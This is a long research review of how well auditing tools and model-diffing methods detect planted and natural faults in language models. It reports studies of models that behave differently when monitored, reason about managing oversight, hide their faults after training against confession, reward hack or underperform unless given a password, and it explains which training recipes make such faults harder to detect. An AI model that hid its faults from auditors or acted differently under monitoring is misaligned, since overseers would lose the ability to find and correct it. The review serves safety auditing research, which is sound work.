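Each condition multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by some factor. Suppose a model misbehaves 0.1 percent of the time, and three conditions each double the odds. An auditor who guesses all three raises the rate to about 0.8 percent, and needs 376 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. By contrast, a planted trigger that raises the rate from 0.14 to 95 percent multiplies the odds by more than 13,000. If a fault depends on several weak conditions, there may be no guess that exposes it immediately.

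Some natural conditions have strong effects. In one environment, the models were supposed to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always did so unless there was a goal conflict, so the conflict worked almost like a trigger. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect an innocent explanation, since the models often stopped to ask the user for clarification. Human oversight, which is closer to what the sleeper agents' year trigger was meant to imitate, had less consistent effects. These figures may also overstate how readily the models misbehave, because the first versions of the environments typically produced no misbehaviour and the team modified them until some appeared.

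A model's belief that it is being tested is harder still to treat as a trigger, because it comes in degrees. *Value Leakage* (2026) rates signs of the belief from 1 to 7 and counts 4 or more as awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separately measures whether a model mentions being tested and whether it can tell tests from real use when asked. The belief also has several causes. For the Claude 4.5 models, Järviniemi and colleagues found that even an explicit goal conflict or threat at most doubled or halved the odds that a model would remark on being tested.

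A model's belief that it is being tested may not affect its behaviour much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested, and that Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. Training the sleeper agents on a year trigger taught them to recognise the trigger and act on it at the same time. A high detection rate on those models is therefore little evidence of how well detection would work on a model that recognises tests well but rarely acts on it, or on one that acts on a vague suspicion.

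Testing a model also changes how often it believes it is in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 percent of prompts when it believes this and never when it suspects a test. If it believes this for 90 percent of real prompts, a random sample of 332 real prompts would probably reveal the fault. If it believes this for only 10 percent of audit prompts, the auditor needs 2,995 of them for the same chance. The auditor can't correct for the difference without knowing what the model believes in each case.

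Tasks that can't be solved honestly, such as a programming problem whose tests contradict its instructions, are easier to audit because an auditor can write as many as needed. But this condition is also a matter of degree. A problem that is hard for one model may be impossible for another, and a model might cheat because it wrongly thinks a problem is impossible. Two models can therefore have different values of $t$ on the same set of problems.

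### Triggers left behind by alignment training

Some faults fall between implants and natural misbehaviour because researchers plant the bad data but not the trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless conversations. On the usual test questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. But the coding format had become an unintended trigger. When a system prompt told the models to format their answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3 percent at 20 percent insecure code and 25.0 percent at 90 percent.

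In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, as a developer might do to repair a misaligned model. After all 10,000, the rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on the usual questions and ten times as high, at 0.41 percent, with the coding prompt. An auditor who guesses the trigger needs about 12 answers to catch the model trained on 20 percent insecure code and about 730 to catch the repaired one. Guessing a trigger therefore helps much less when alignment training has weakened the behaviour it sets off.

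The cues can also be hard to guess. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7 percent of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none of those about being bored on a road trip. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that an auditor who hadn't seen the training data would think of fish.

Their experiments with *inoculation prompting* produced even less predictable triggers. This method adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the unwanted behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent. The training data contained answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the added instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without the instruction, most of the resulting GPT-4.1 models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With it,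 they almost always did. Telling them *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought out the persona at substantial rates. When the system prompt was "When roleplaying, be funny!", models that differed only in their random seed ranged from never claiming to be Hitler to doing so 90 percent of the time. The training recipe therefore doesn't determine how sharply the behaviour responds to such a cue, so a detection limit for this kind of fault would have to be measured across many seeds.

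In a more realistic case, misalignment appears under a broader condition. Dubiński and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that had learned to reward hack in reinforcement learning. Later safety training removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some agentic tests. An auditor can try agentic tasks without knowing the training data, so a limit measured with a rare trigger string would probably be too pessimistic here.

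Reinforcement learning can also greatly strengthen a condition's effect on behaviour. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, gave the model Kimi K2.6 the goal of helping as many people as possible and taught it how oversight works, without showing it any examples of behaving differently when watched. They then rewarded it for following company policies that served users badly, such as selling them a plan they didn't need. Every training episode was monitored, and the model could learn this from a file in its workspace. Before this training, it followed the policies 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when not. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points.

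This behaviour is still partly planted. A control model without the added traits developed no such gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour in two of the three environments, and the team chose the wording of the requests to bring out more reasoning about avoiding shutdown in order to keep helping users. But nobody demonstrated the switch or rewarded it over obeying at all times, so a sharp response to a cue doesn't by itself show that a behaviour was planted. An auditor who left the monitoring file in place would have $t = 0$ and would never see the model break a policy because it was unmonitored, however many tests they ran. Removing the file would reveal the gap within a few episodes. Reading the model's reasoning might also reveal it, because the model reasoned about oversight as something to manage in 92 to 100 percent of the cases where it complied under monitoring.

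## Why does narrow fine-tuning leave traces that ordinary training does not?

An auditor can find many implants without guessing the trigger. Some tools run the model with the implant and the original model on ordinary text and compare their activations, an approach known as *model diffing*. They often find signs of the implant even when the text is unrelated to the planted behaviour. However, the tools may be detecting the way researchers plant faults, and ordinary training may leave nothing similar to detect.

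Most of the evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025), which examined 33 models with planted traits, fine-tuned from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been given a false belief, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, through synthetic document fine-tuning. Six were broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Six were trained to play a guessing game in which they gave hints about a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

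### Reading the training data off unrelated text

Minder and colleagues began by measuring the same average difference in middle-layer activations between a planted model and its original that Wang and colleagues use to score detectability. With $h$ for the activations and $x_i$ for the 10,000 random web texts, the difference at each of the first five tokens is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i}\big(h^{\text{planted}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\big), \qquad j = 1,\dots,5$$

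Averaging over many texts removes most of what is specific to any one of them. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles questions about cakes, the average over random web pages should contain little about cakes.

The team then used Patchscope to translate the average difference into words. Patchscope gives the model a prompt with a simple pattern of repetition ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") followed by a question mark. The team replaced the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the average difference. The model then tends to continue with a word that the inserted activation represents. For a Gemma model with the false cake beliefs, the most likely word was "Culinary". Across the planted models, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data at the most revealing of the five positions.

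They also added the difference to the planted model's activations while it answered 20 ordinary requests, as strongly as they could without making the answers incoherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained to favor cats produced "a cozy cat coffee", and a model trained on risky financial advice produced investment tips. In general, the steered answers were much closer to the fine-tuning data than the unsteered ones were.

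Finally, they gave an agent based on GPT-5 the decoded words, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each request, and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Some versions of the agent could also send prompts to both models. Another model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant that the agent had identified the broad objective, and a 4 or 5 required details. For comparison, other agents could only chat with the models.

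| Agent | Prompts allowed | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent given the activation differences but no prompts therefore did better than one given only 50 prompts. The gap was wider with a weaker agent. In an earlier forum post with the same title (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and Nanda reported 97 percent with activation differences and 5 prompts, compared with 12 percent with 50 prompts alone.

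A grade of 2 is easy to earn, though. For a false belief, the agent only has to identify the rough topic. For a model trained on bad medical advice, "medicine" is enough, so an agent could earn a 2 without noticing any misalignment. The agent reliably detected misaligned data or odd behaviour from the activation differences alone in three of the six models trained on bad advice. All 33 models also had something to find, and the agents knew they were looking for the purpose of some fine-tuning, so the 91 percent has no accompanying false-positive rate and can't be turned into a detection limit.

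These comparisons also used an unusually convenient original model, which differed from the planted model only by the planting. An auditor may have only a much earlier version, so Minder and colleagues also compared some of the planted models with the version that existed before chat training, the broad fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The difference then included all of the chat training as well as the implant, which was a few thousand training steps on documents about one subject. The traces were weaker but still legible, and the agent's grades were not significantly different across five false beliefs in two models.

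### Overfitting to what every example shares

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every document in the cake dataset is about baking, so during fine-tuning a model can predict the documents better if it represents baking regardless of the input. Nothing in the data penalises this, because the dataset contains no documents on other topics.

Training would favour such a constant shift because the pushes towards it accumulate across examples. Suppose each example pushes the activations partly in a direction that all the examples share and partly in a random direction of its own. After 10,000 examples, the shared pushes add up to 10,000 times a single push, while the random ones mostly cancel out and add up to about 100 times. In the discussion under the forum post, the team says it expects even the first batch of data to promote the shift.

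They tested the explanation by undoing the shift and checking how well the model still predicted text. At every position, they replaced the part of the planted model's activation that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original model:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{planted}} - P\big(h^{\text{planted}} - h^{\text{original}}\big), \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

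This reverses the effect of fine-tuning along one direction only. If the shift is overfitting, removing it should raise the model's loss on the fine-tuning documents and lower its loss on general text.

The first prediction held for all three models they tried, a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma. The second held for Qwen and Llama. For Gemma, loss on general text rose slightly, but it rose about as much when they replaced activations along directions unrelated to the implant. They suspect that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that restoring any of the original activations disrupted the model. This explanation is plausible, so the Gemma result neither supports nor contradicts the second prediction.

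The comparison directions were differences between pairs of the original model's own activations on chat data. They make the test more convincing than random directions would, since the model might hardly use a random direction. Replacing activations along the comparison directions usually had almost no effect, so the effect of removing the shift was not just the result of disturbing the model.

Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. One is that the traces are a side effect of LoRA's limits on the weight change, since most of the planted models were made with LoRA. But the traces were slightly stronger when the team trained all the weights. In one fully trained Gemma model, the team could even read relevant words from the planted model's activations without subtracting the original model's. The other explanation is that the traces are confined to the start of a text. Later positions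 generally carried less information, but the agent could still learn something about the objective from them.

Blocking the shift during training weakened the traces only modestly. The team retrained three models, removing the five average-difference directions from the middle layer at every step. Judging by the agent's grades, this helped in only one of the models. Perhaps the models learned to represent the shared subject in other directions, since representing it still reduced the training loss.

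### Diluting the implant

If the traces arise because every example shares a subject, adding examples about other subjects should weaken them. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 planted documents and added ordinary web text, in amounts ranging from one web text for every ten planted documents to two for every planted document. They used three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They also gave each model a belief score for the planted fact, which averaged its results on a two-option question, an open question, and a choice between a true and a false account.

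A ratio of 1:0.1 already weakened the traces considerably. At 1:1, no agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting. At 1:2, steered text was hardly closer to the planted documents than it would have been without a trace, although some relevant words could still be decoded from the Qwen model.

In Llama, the traces fell to the original model's level at a ratio of 1:0.1, but the implanted belief also weakened, so a weaker implant may explain part of the drop. Qwen and Gemma kept much more of their implanted belief as their traces faded, so they are better evidence that a fault can become harder to read without becoming much weaker.

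This complicates the choice between the share and the number of poisoned examples as a unit of dose. Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data to a fixed number of poisoned examples made little difference to whether a backdoor worked. Here, too, the number of planted documents was fixed, and the belief largely survived dilution in two models, but the success of the detection method depended heavily on the share. The number of poisoned examples may therefore predict what a model does without predicting whether an auditor can detect it. The number of training steps would be even more misleading, because the 1:2 models trained for three times as many steps as the undiluted ones and were much harder to read.

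A rough calculation shows how dilution might work. Suppose a constant shift of size $b$ lowers the loss on planted documents by $gb$ but also costs $kb^2/2$ on every text, planted or not. With $m$ web texts per planted document, the total change in loss per planted document is

$$-gb + \frac{(1+m)\,k\,b^2}{2}, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad b = \frac{g}{(1+m)\,k}$$

At a 1:2 ratio, the best shift is a third of its undiluted size and gives 56 percent of the undiluted benefit on planted documents. This is close to what the team measured when it repeated the projection test on the 1:2 models, where removing the shift hurt predictions on the planted documents about half as much as before.

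At 1:0.1, however, the calculation predicts that the shift will shrink by only 9 percent, and the observed traces shrank far more. This is probably because a model doesn't have to apply the same shift to every text. A uniform dataset doesn't teach the model when to apply the shift, but once the data include a few other subjects, the model can lower its loss by representing baking only where the context suggests it. A little variety may therefore remove much of the artefact.

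Using fewer planted documents also weakened the traces when the team tested two of the false beliefs on a Qwen model, but it weakened the beliefs too. Because the fault and its trace both shrink, a series of models trained on progressively fewer documents can look like a sensible strength scale. Dilution shows that the two do not always weaken together. In the discussion under the forum post, the team said they expected blending the planted model's weights with the original's to act like fewer training steps rather than like dilution, because the shift forms before the blending, but they had not tested this.

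The results for misaligned models were less clear-cut than those for models trained on false beliefs. Minder and colleagues retrained the misaligned models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice, this time mixed with unrelated chat data. The models still gave misaligned answers, in some cases slightly less often, but the kind of bad advice affected the rate much more than the dilution did. With this amount of dilution, the traces became weaker but did not disappear, and the agent with access to them still got better grades than the best chat-only agent. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't seem to depend on the full strength of the trace, a question the team had left open in the forum post.

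### Broad tuning leaves little to read

Dilution makes narrow training a little broader. To see what broad training does by itself, Minder and colleagues applied the same method to ordinary chat training, comparing three Qwen and Llama models before and after it. Neither the words decoded from the average activation difference nor the text steered with it differed clearly from the baselines. The only exception was at one position in a Qwen model, where seven Chinese phrases such as "under the condition" counted as relevant to chat.

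Chat training probably leaves such faint traces because its data are varied. They cover thousands of subjects, and no single subject is useful to represent all the time. The amount of training can't explain the faintness, since chat training uses far more data than any of the implants and changes the model's behaviour much more visibly.

This comparison is limited because the method turns activations into words, and "cake" is much easier to express in a word than "behaves like a helpful assistant". The team also had no access to the developers' chat data, so they judged which words were relevant using a public dataset and a generic description of chat training. Chat training might leave a strong constant shift that does not correspond to any recognisable topic. The result shows that this method can't read such a shift, which is what matters for a detection limit measured with this method,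 but it is weaker evidence about tools that don't rely on words.

Three image-reading models fell between the two extremes. Another group had adapted them to biomedical images, food and satellite pictures, using more varied examples than the implant datasets contained. The traces were almost absent, although steering still revealed a slight bias. Even so, an agent that saw only the activation differences did clearly better than a chat-only agent with 50 prompts. When the first agent could also send five prompts, it lost this advantage, often because it got sidetracked describing imaginary pictures to the models. So even a faint trace can be informative, and an agent can fail even when the activations contain useful information.

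### What a limit on narrow implants measures

These results suggest that some detection limits are artefacts of how the faults were planted. Suppose the makers of a tool plant a fault at several strengths, each time with narrow data, and record the weakest one they catch. If the tool detects the constant shift, its success depends on the size of that shift, which depends on how uniform the training data were. A naturally misaligned model would have learned its fault alongside thousands of other things, so its shift might be much smaller or absent. The tool could then miss a fault much stronger than the weakest planted one it caught.

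The dilution experiments suggest how large the error could be. In the forum post, an agent with activation differences scored 3 on a model trained on 16,000 undiluted documents that falsely claimed Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban. When the training set also contained an equal amount of web text, every agent scored 1. In the later experiments, even 40,000 documents diluted at the same ratio did not bring the average grade above 2. If a grade above 2 counts as detection, the limit is below 16,000 documents for the undiluted recipe and above 40,000 for the diluted one. This comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different versions of the agent. Both recipes are still narrower than ordinary training.

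The problem is worse because the trace seems to reflect the subject of the training data, not the fault itself. The method worked on models with harmless implants, such as a love of cats. In some early experiments, the team also added the activation difference from a cake model to the original model, which then began to write scientific-sounding documents about baking, without the cake model's false facts. The difference had carried the topic and style of the training documents but apparently not their errors. An auditor who finds "baking" in a model's activations has a useful lead and can ask about oven temperatures, but would presumably find the same thing in a model trained on 40,000 accurate documents about cakes.

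As a control, researchers could train a twin of each planted model on equally narrow data about the same subject but without the fault, for instance good medical advice instead of bad. If a tool flags the twin as often as the planted model, it is detecting narrow training, but if it flags only the planted model, at least part of its signal comes from the fault. Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoor controls had the same purpose, and the trigger ranked just as high in them.

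The argument applies more to some tools than to others. An auditor who tests whether a model cheats on programming tasks observes the behaviour directly and doesn't need the trace. But narrow training can also make a behavioural audit too easy. *Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes how Slocum planted false facts in models to build test cases for auditors. The models sometimes brought up the facts in conversations only tangentially related to them, which made the auditors' task too easy. After he mixed the training documents with generic data, the models still believed the facts but seemed less preoccupied with them. Cloud and Slocum consider these models a better approximation to naturally arising behaviour.

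They call this problem *salience* and list two others. One is *fragility*. They suspect that what a model learns from narrow data generalises less well and is less robust to a change of context. The other is *underspecification*. Narrow data don't show how the model should behave in most situations, so it can develop strange behaviour there that a broader training set would have corrected. They suggest emergent misalignment as an example.

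These problems can push a detection limit in opposite directions. A salient implant is easier to find than a natural fault, and the strange side effects of underspecified training may give an auditor extra clues. A fragile implant may appear in fewer situations than a natural fault, which would make it harder to find through conversation. It may also be easier to remove, which would make a tool for repairing models look more effective than it is. Adjusting every limit by the same factor therefore cannot correct for narrow training.

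The size of the problem has been estimated for one case, password-locked models. These models perform a task badly unless the prompt contains a password, and researchers use them to study how much training it takes to bring out a hidden ability. In a comment on Cloud and Slocum's post, a researcher who had worked on these models described a small toy experiment in which locks added by fine-tuning were more fragile than locks trained in from scratch. The researcher's best guess was that the published results understated the number of training examples needed by a factor of 2 to 10, but not by more than 100. The researcher was not very confident in this range.

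### How narrow is ordinary training?

The strongest objection is that developers' own training may be narrower than the argument assumes. Cloud and Slocum themselves point out that the later stages of training a frontier model are probably much narrower than pretraining, and that some companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data of their choice. One commenter goes further, saying that every known training technique other than pretraining on web text is narrow and produces the same problems in frontier models. The response was that this is a matter of degree, since researchers' datasets are narrower still.

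The response seems right about the models Minder and colleagues examined, in which chat training left almost no readable trace. It is less certain for a model whose training ends with a long stage of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Such training might leave a readable trace of programming, but an auditor could not tell from that whether the model had learned to solve the problems or to cheat on the tests. A natural fault acquired this way could therefore leave a strong trace and still be hard to distinguish from the effects of the intended training.

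Cloud and Slocum also suggest that some future faults might resemble narrow implants. A model that schemes against its developers may represent the scheme even during unrelated tasks, much as the planted models represented baking while reading random web pages. If so, tools that detect such constant representations would be useful, and narrowly planted models would be reasonable test cases for them. This is a guess, since nobody has examined such scheming models, but it is a reason to include some salient implants in a test set alongside less salient ones.

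Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about planted models as tests if researchers make them more realistic. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still acquires the intended fault. They also say it is still unclear what mechanism produces the traces and under what conditions it appears. Their graders were language models, which agreed well on how good the agent's descriptions were but only moderately on which decoded words were relevant.

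Dilution may also be unreliable. Szablewski and colleagues later found that it made some implants harder to read and others easier, and Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data. Even where dilution works, passing this test shows only that a model lacks the artefact the test detects. Minder and colleagues could recognise the constant shift because it could be read as plain words about the training topic, and narrow training may leave other artefacts that are harder to recognise.

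## Are two models that misbehave equally often equally easy to detect?

Behaviour rate is the best remaining candidate for a common scale. Anyone can measure it for natural or planted faults by counting bad answers, without needing training records. But a detection limit stated as a behaviour rate applies to natural faults only if models that misbehave equally often are about equally easy to catch, however they were trained. Researchers have tested this on planted faults and found that it mostly isn't true.

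### One behaviour, four recipes

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools, but it also shows how much the training method can affect detection. For each of 14 behaviours, they trained four versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two versions learned the behaviour from chat transcripts and two from documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess. They trained half of the models on conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. For the other half, they used a stronger method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say.

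An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest configuration (document-trained models with the milder training against confession) and 22.2 percent on the hardest (transcript-trained models with KTO).

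These models did not all misbehave equally often, so a difference in behaviour rate could explain part of the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the rates but did not try to equalise them. The measurements are also too coarse to match models closely by rate afterwards, because with 50 scenarios per model, a measured rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

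Still, behaviour rate probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When the agent could only chat, it succeeded in 40.2 percent of runs on document-trained models and about 34 percent on transcript-trained ones, both with the milder training against confession. The most successful tool, which used a helper model to write many openings of raw text for the audited model to continue, raised success on the document-trained models to 86.6 percent but helped much less on the transcript-trained ones. This makes sense, because a model trained on documents about its own fault has learned to write such documents. If the document-trained models were easier to audit just because they misbehaved more often, the chat-only agent should also have done much better on them, but it did only slightly better.

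The usefulness of tools that read or change activations also depended on the training recipe. On document-trained models with the milder training, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained with KTO, the agent did 3 to 4 points worse with the tools than without them.

Another example is a model that gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and the activation-based tools didn't help. But when a tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who mentioned working at Anthropic, and the agent identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model's training data were full of such users. A model that picked up the same favouritism in ordinary training might flatter Anthropic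 staff just as often, but such users would probably be less common in its training data, so this tool might find nothing.

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that nobody knows which of their configurations is closest to a future frontier model, so developers should test auditing tools on many configurations. Their results alone can't separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the behaviour rate.

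### Does the model show the fault at all?

An audit's success rate is hard to interpret if some of the models barely have the fault. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* before using AuditBench models to test a new method. They screened 13 of the behaviours in smaller versions of the models, based on Qwen3-14B, against two preregistered criteria. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to trigger prompts, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its margin over the unmodified Qwen model had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

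Seven of the 13 models passed. The six that failed were supposed to flatter users, defer to users who were wrong, promote themselves, favour Russian interests, write reward functions that an AI could exploit, and hide messages about AI welfare in synthetic data.

Some of these failures may come from the scoring. The flattery that Sheshadri and colleagues planted is meant to be sensible and appropriate, but Kane and colleagues' grader scored unwarranted praise of poor work, so a model that gave only fitting compliments could score zero. The planted preference for Russia is meant to be subtle, but the grader did not count a slant if the answer ended in a neutral conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues had found, using their own scoring, that the Qwen versions displayed the planted behaviours.

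Both measurements could be right, and that is a problem for behaviour rate as a unit. The same flattering model might have a high rate or a low one depending on what the grader counts as flattery. An auditor who wants to compare it with a naturally flattering model has to use the same prompts and the same rubric for both. (The Qwen models are not the Llama models behind the 51.3 and 22.2 percent figures, so the check doesn't show how many of those were weak.)

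The method that Kane and colleagues were testing can also reveal differences between models that misbehave equally often. It fine-tunes a model on examples of a suspicious behaviour, changing only a small, randomly chosen part of the trainable weights, and measures how quickly the model learns the behaviour. The examples were related to each planted fault but not identical to it. For instance, the examples for the model that was sceptical of AI legislation dismissed companies' internal safety checks. Before this training, the planted model and the unmodified Qwen model both rarely behaved like the examples. When 10 to 20 percent of the weights could change, the planted model learned the behaviour clearly faster than the unmodified model in all seven cases.

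So an auditor who measured only how often each model dismissed safety checks would have found the two models similar. This isn't yet evidence about practical audits. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, and an auditor must already suspect roughly the right behaviour to choose the examples for it.

### Holding the behaviour rate fixed

Szablewski and colleagues ran the best direct test, tuning the training of their models until the behaviour rates nearly matched. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo2-1B and a Gemma model of about the same size. One set of models was trained to treat eight false facts about baking cakes as true, another to favour Italian dishes whenever food came up, and the third to mention submarines in military contexts. There were 61 models in total, not counting those trained on other planted models'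 answers.

Six of the seven recipes start from a finished model and fine-tune it with DPO, transcripts or synthetic documents, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, called *integrated*, is meant to be closer to how a quirk might arise by itself. OLMo's developers have published its whole training pipeline, so the team could change some of the data in the DPO stage that helped turn it into an assistant, and then rerun that stage. For the Italian food quirk they rewrote existing answers to fit the quirk, and for the others they added new pairs. The quirk data was then a small part of a large and varied dataset.

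With few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it at rates within 6 points of the integrated version's. The team also gave an AI investigator samples of the models' answers to check whether it could identify the quirk from those alone, and it usually couldn't. The quirk was too easy to identify this way in the OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents, so the team left them out of the main results.

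They then tried to find the quirks with four tools:

- An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. An AI investigator who didn't know the quirk had to work it out from the answers.
- Steering with the average activation difference, as Minder and colleagues had done, after which an investigator compared the steered answers with ordinary ones.
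- The *logit lens*, which translates activations from the middle of a model into words as if they came from its last layer.
- The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which works like the logit lens but corrects for how a model's representations change from layer to layer.

For most combinations of quirk and tool, the quirk was far easier to detect with some training recipes than with others, even though the models showed it about equally often. A recipe that made one quirk easy to detect could make another hard to detect, and switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed how the recipes ranked.

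The closest thing to a pattern was that quirks were hard to detect in integrated models. With the activation oracle and with steering, these models were essentially the hardest or second hardest for every quirk and both base models. With the logit lens, Italian food was an exception. Of these results, this pattern matters most for natural faults, because the integrated recipe looks most like ordinary training.

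Random variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences. When the team retrained the OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders, the results varied much less than they did between recipes. But the cake quirk was generally hard to read, which left less room for the results to vary, and the team did not repeat the retraining for the other quirks.

### What a model inherits from another model's answers

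Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 *students*, each of which learned a quirk from the answers of a planted model, its teacher. Each student started from a clean model of the other type, so a Gemma student learned from an OLMo teacher and vice versa. They did this to avoid subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs through signals with no visible connection to the trait. They matched each student's behaviour rate to its teacher's as closely as they could.

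The students were much harder to read. The table gives the average accuracy of the investigator who used the activation oracle.

| Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated models only | 10.8% |
| All students of directly trained models | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

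The team suspects that ordinary implants are detectable partly because their training data are written in an unnatural style. A student model is not trained on text in that style, because its teacher's answers sound normal for the teacher except for the quirk.

The students' results give some support to this explanation. All the students were trained on transcripts, so the planting method was the same, but accuracy ranged from 5.6 to 28.9 percent depending on which teacher wrote the transcripts. Something in the text must have made the difference. Similarly, when the team replaced the data for the submarine quirk with generated data and kept the training method and behaviour rate the same, the resulting models were consistently harder to read. Nobody has identified which features of the text are responsible.

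Two models that learned the same quirk by the same method and show it equally often may therefore not be equally easy to detect. Training records that list the method, the number of examples and the resulting behaviour rate would leave out something that strongly affects detection.

### Dilution at a matched rate

Minder and colleagues found that adding unrelated data made implants harder to read, but some of their implants also became weaker. Szablewski and colleagues held the behaviour rate fixed and got inconsistent results. In eight comparisons between OLMo models, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data substantially changed the oracle's accuracy in four, lowering it in two and raising it in two, and made little difference in the other four. Among the student models, mixing lowered accuracy by an average of 17.4 points when the teacher had trained on transcripts and raised it by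 9.8 points when the teacher had trained on documents.

This doesn't refute the earlier results, which came from different models, quirks and tools. In the logit lens comparisons where the difference exceeded the noise, diluted models tended to be somewhat harder to read. But dilution doesn't guarantee a harder test, so researchers who want one need to measure the difficulty.

Dilution can also introduce a new artefact. When Wang and colleagues mixed chat data into the training of their clinical models, the models' written reasoning became easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons. The models had picked up the formatting of the chat data. With one chat dataset, 11.1 percent of their written solutions to maths problems used bullet-point lists, compared with 1.5 percent for the original model. Before dilution, these models had almost no readable trace in their activations,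 so there was little to remove.

### Could small differences in rate explain the results?

The behaviour rates in the matched experiment differed by a few points, which could have affected the oracle's accuracy. If a quirk appears in 70 percent of answers and accuracy is proportional to the behaviour rate, a 6-point drop in the rate would lower accuracy from 41.1 percent to about 38 percent. The integrated models averaged 10.8 percent. For a 6-point difference to explain that result, accuracy would have to fall far more steeply than in proportion to the rate.

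Nobody knows how steeply readability falls as a quirk's rate falls, because Szablewski and colleagues did not train any quirk at several rates. Quirks with higher rates did tend to be easier to read, but these were different quirks, and a preference for Italian food may be easier to put into words than a set of false facts about cakes. The researchers recommend training each quirk at several matched rates to settle this.

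Such a series would also show the size of the recipe's effect as a difference in behaviour rate. If accuracy were proportional to the rate, a student that shows its quirk 70 percent of the time would be about as hard to read as a directly trained model that shows it 28 percent of the time. If accuracy rose more steeply with the rate, the equivalent rate would be closer to 70 percent. Without the series, the experiment shows that behaviour rate alone doesn't determine detectability, but it gives no way to correct for the recipe.

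The experiment has other limits. Models with about a billion parameters are probably too small for sophisticated deception, and none of the quirks was harmful. The integrated recipe also changes only one stage of training. The team has not tested quirks planted in earlier stages, but expects them to be even harder to detect because later training would mix them more thoroughly with everything else the model learns.

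In one case, though, matching the rate may have been enough. The main results come from comparing a planted model with its original, but when the oracle read the Italian food models on their own, its scores were roughly the same for every recipe. This condition is arguably more realistic, because an auditor of a frontier model often has no clean original to compare it with. But tools generally performed worse without a comparison, and it would not be very reassuring if a detection limit applied to every recipe because the tool was about equally poor at detecting all of them.

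### Equal rates in healthy and damaged models

Part of the remaining variation may come from side effects of planting. Wang and colleagues re-examined two of the cake models, both of which showed the quirk about 71 percent of the time. When given ordinary chat requests, one answered normally and the other fell into repeating itself. The logit lens turned up words related to the quirk more often in the model that answered normally.

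The same tendency appeared across 19 of the OLMo models. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), gave better answers in ordinary chat (0.61) and reasoned more like the original model (0.58). With this tool, testing on damaged models could therefore make natural faults look harder to detect than they are, whereas the usual worry is that crude planting makes a fault too easy to find.

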